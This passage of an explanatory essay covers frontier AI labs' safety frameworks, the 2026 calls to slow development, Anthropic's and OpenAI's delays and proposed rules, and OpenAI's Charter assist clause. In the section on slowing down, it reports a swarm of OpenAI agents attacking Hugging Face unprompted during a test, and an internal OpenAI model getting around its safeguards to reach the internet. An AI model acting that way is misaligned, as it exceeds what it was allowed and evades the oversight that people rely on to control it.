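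The later laboratories may also have made the race safer. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks in December 2023 and May 2024. GovAI writes that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is the best evidence for the Race to the Top, because laws also apply to companies that ignored Anthropic's example.

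The main practice to spread among the laboratories was assessing and reporting risks. thezvi values the risk reports, which often reveal things embarrassing to the companies that write them, but does not see how a law could stop an unwilling company from writing a useless one. The promise to pause was the commitment most likely to cost a company money, and Anthropic itself has given it up.

### Why comparing the laboratories does not settle it

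Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the years since he left OpenAI had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" of two approaches. Comparing the companies can show that Anthropic behaved better than OpenAI in particular ways, such as investing early in research on what happens inside a model, but not whether founding Anthropic was good for the world, because the two companies kept affecting each other.

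Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can mislead because Anthropic may have changed how OpenAI behaves. If Anthropic's example made OpenAI more careful, the two companies would look more alike, and the comparison would understate the good Anthropic had done. If competition from Anthropic made OpenAI careless, Anthropic would look better by comparison even though it had made things worse. Researchers testing a drug avoid this problem by making sure that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient, but nobody can do that with companies that hire each other's staff and compete for the same customers.

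Comparing the years before and after a laboratory's founding is no easier, because chips became faster, investors became more interested and researchers learned how to train larger models at about the same time. Isolating the effect of OpenAI or Anthropic would also require knowing what Google and the others would have done without it. The people best placed to judge this are employees of those companies.

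### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026) quotes its central request, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. The signatories were asking for a way to slow down if it became necessary, rather than for a pause, and no laboratory could provide that by itself.

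Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as AI systems helped to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought that if slowing down gave researchers even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger.

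He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Starting with evaluators makes sense because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if each can check that the others are keeping it.

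*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Hassabis and Musk expressed support too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding capabilities would not address recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the laboratories.

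ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Zuckerberg had implied there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and had pointed out that Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He is right that companies need no agreement if each can be trusted to delay when it should, but Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge suggest that not every company can.

Governments were the larger obstacle. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

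Karpf questioned whether the industry should set its own pace. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was ahead and preparing to sell shares. The leading company gains from any agreement that slows everyone down, because it keeps its lead. That is a reason to let somebody else write the terms, though it does not make the agreement bad.

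### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said the pause carried a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic's main delay was to its next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a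 model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that smaller research projects continued.

Anthropic also began to test a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security research may go ahead. The wait is meant to give people time to study each new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next.

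Amodei wants a law to do more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- They must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before its release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or approved third parties must test and audit their models, and the authorities can block a model that poses unacceptable risks.
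- Independent evaluators must have access close to that of employees.
- After a large advance in capability, they must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and a regulator can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop them from training or deploying a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities.

The last of these resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every company and a regulator would enforce it. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the promise. It is also an admission that the Race to the Top was not enough. Amodei writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

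A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

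Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. A longer piece is harder to predict, so two equally good models can get different scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article also notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

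Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's delay means much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. It also released new models on time, on 22 September and 9 November. The same criticism applies to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. But Tech Trenches accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

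Embedded evaluators are supposed to answer such doubts. thezvi reports that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders therefore still have to rely mostly on what the companies tell them.

A six-week delay is slightly shorter than the average time between changes of lead, so it is long enough for Anthropic to lose its position, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. A 60-to-90-day wait would be harder for a company to adopt alone, which is a good reason to require it by law.

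Competition law is another reason, because a court may treat rival companies that privately agree to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, though his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Some observers suspect that the laboratories would also benefit from a slowdown, since each new model costs far more than the last and investors might welcome a pause.

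By early December 2026, both leading companies had delayed work on their most capable models at some cost, which was more than they had done in earlier years. They had not agreed on a common limit, and no law required one.

### The assist clause

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does, and to help that project instead. This assist clause goes further than a promise to slow down. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

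The clause largely leaves OpenAI to judge whether the other project shares its values, whether it is careful enough and how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI never explained what help it would give. It might lend researchers and computers, or hand over its models.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026 and has not announced that it has withdrawn the assist clause. But the clause no longer seems to guide the company. Euronews (2026) observed that the new principles Altman published that April do not mention stepping aside for another project. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the five that guide its work. In *Our principles*, the company also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". It could keep that promise by stating whether the assist clause still applies.

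OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the assist clause. The nearest it came was in November 2023, when, according to Reuters, the board that had just dismissed Altman approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. The directors are not known to have cited the clause as a reason for the approach, and they were trying to resolve a crisis of their own.

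By late 2026, Anthropic was a plausible candidate under the Charter's clause. It was at or near the front, and Altman had publicly agreed with its chief executive about the need for caution. But the clause applies only if another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and when the lead changes every seven weeks, OpenAI can nearly always expect to be ahead again soon. If both companies had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, the Charter would not clearly tell OpenAI to stop. The clause would be easiest to apply if one project were far ahead, but the rushed finish it was meant to prevent is most likely when two are level.

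Helping a competitor would also be much harder now than in 2018, when OpenAI had donors instead of shareholders. Investors have put money into OpenAI expecting it to compete, and competition law might forbid some forms of help. OpenAI's directors would have some legal protection, because the 2025 restructuring requires them to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. They would still have to persuade employees whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

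OpenAI's leaders also now describe the contest differently. In their November essay, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they favoured an ecosystem "in which many companies can succeed" over a race with a single winner. The assist clause made sense if one project would reach AGI first and the others had to decide whether to chase it. If OpenAI expects many companies to keep competing after AGI, it has little reason to stop competing and help one of them, and more reason to ask for rules that slow them all.
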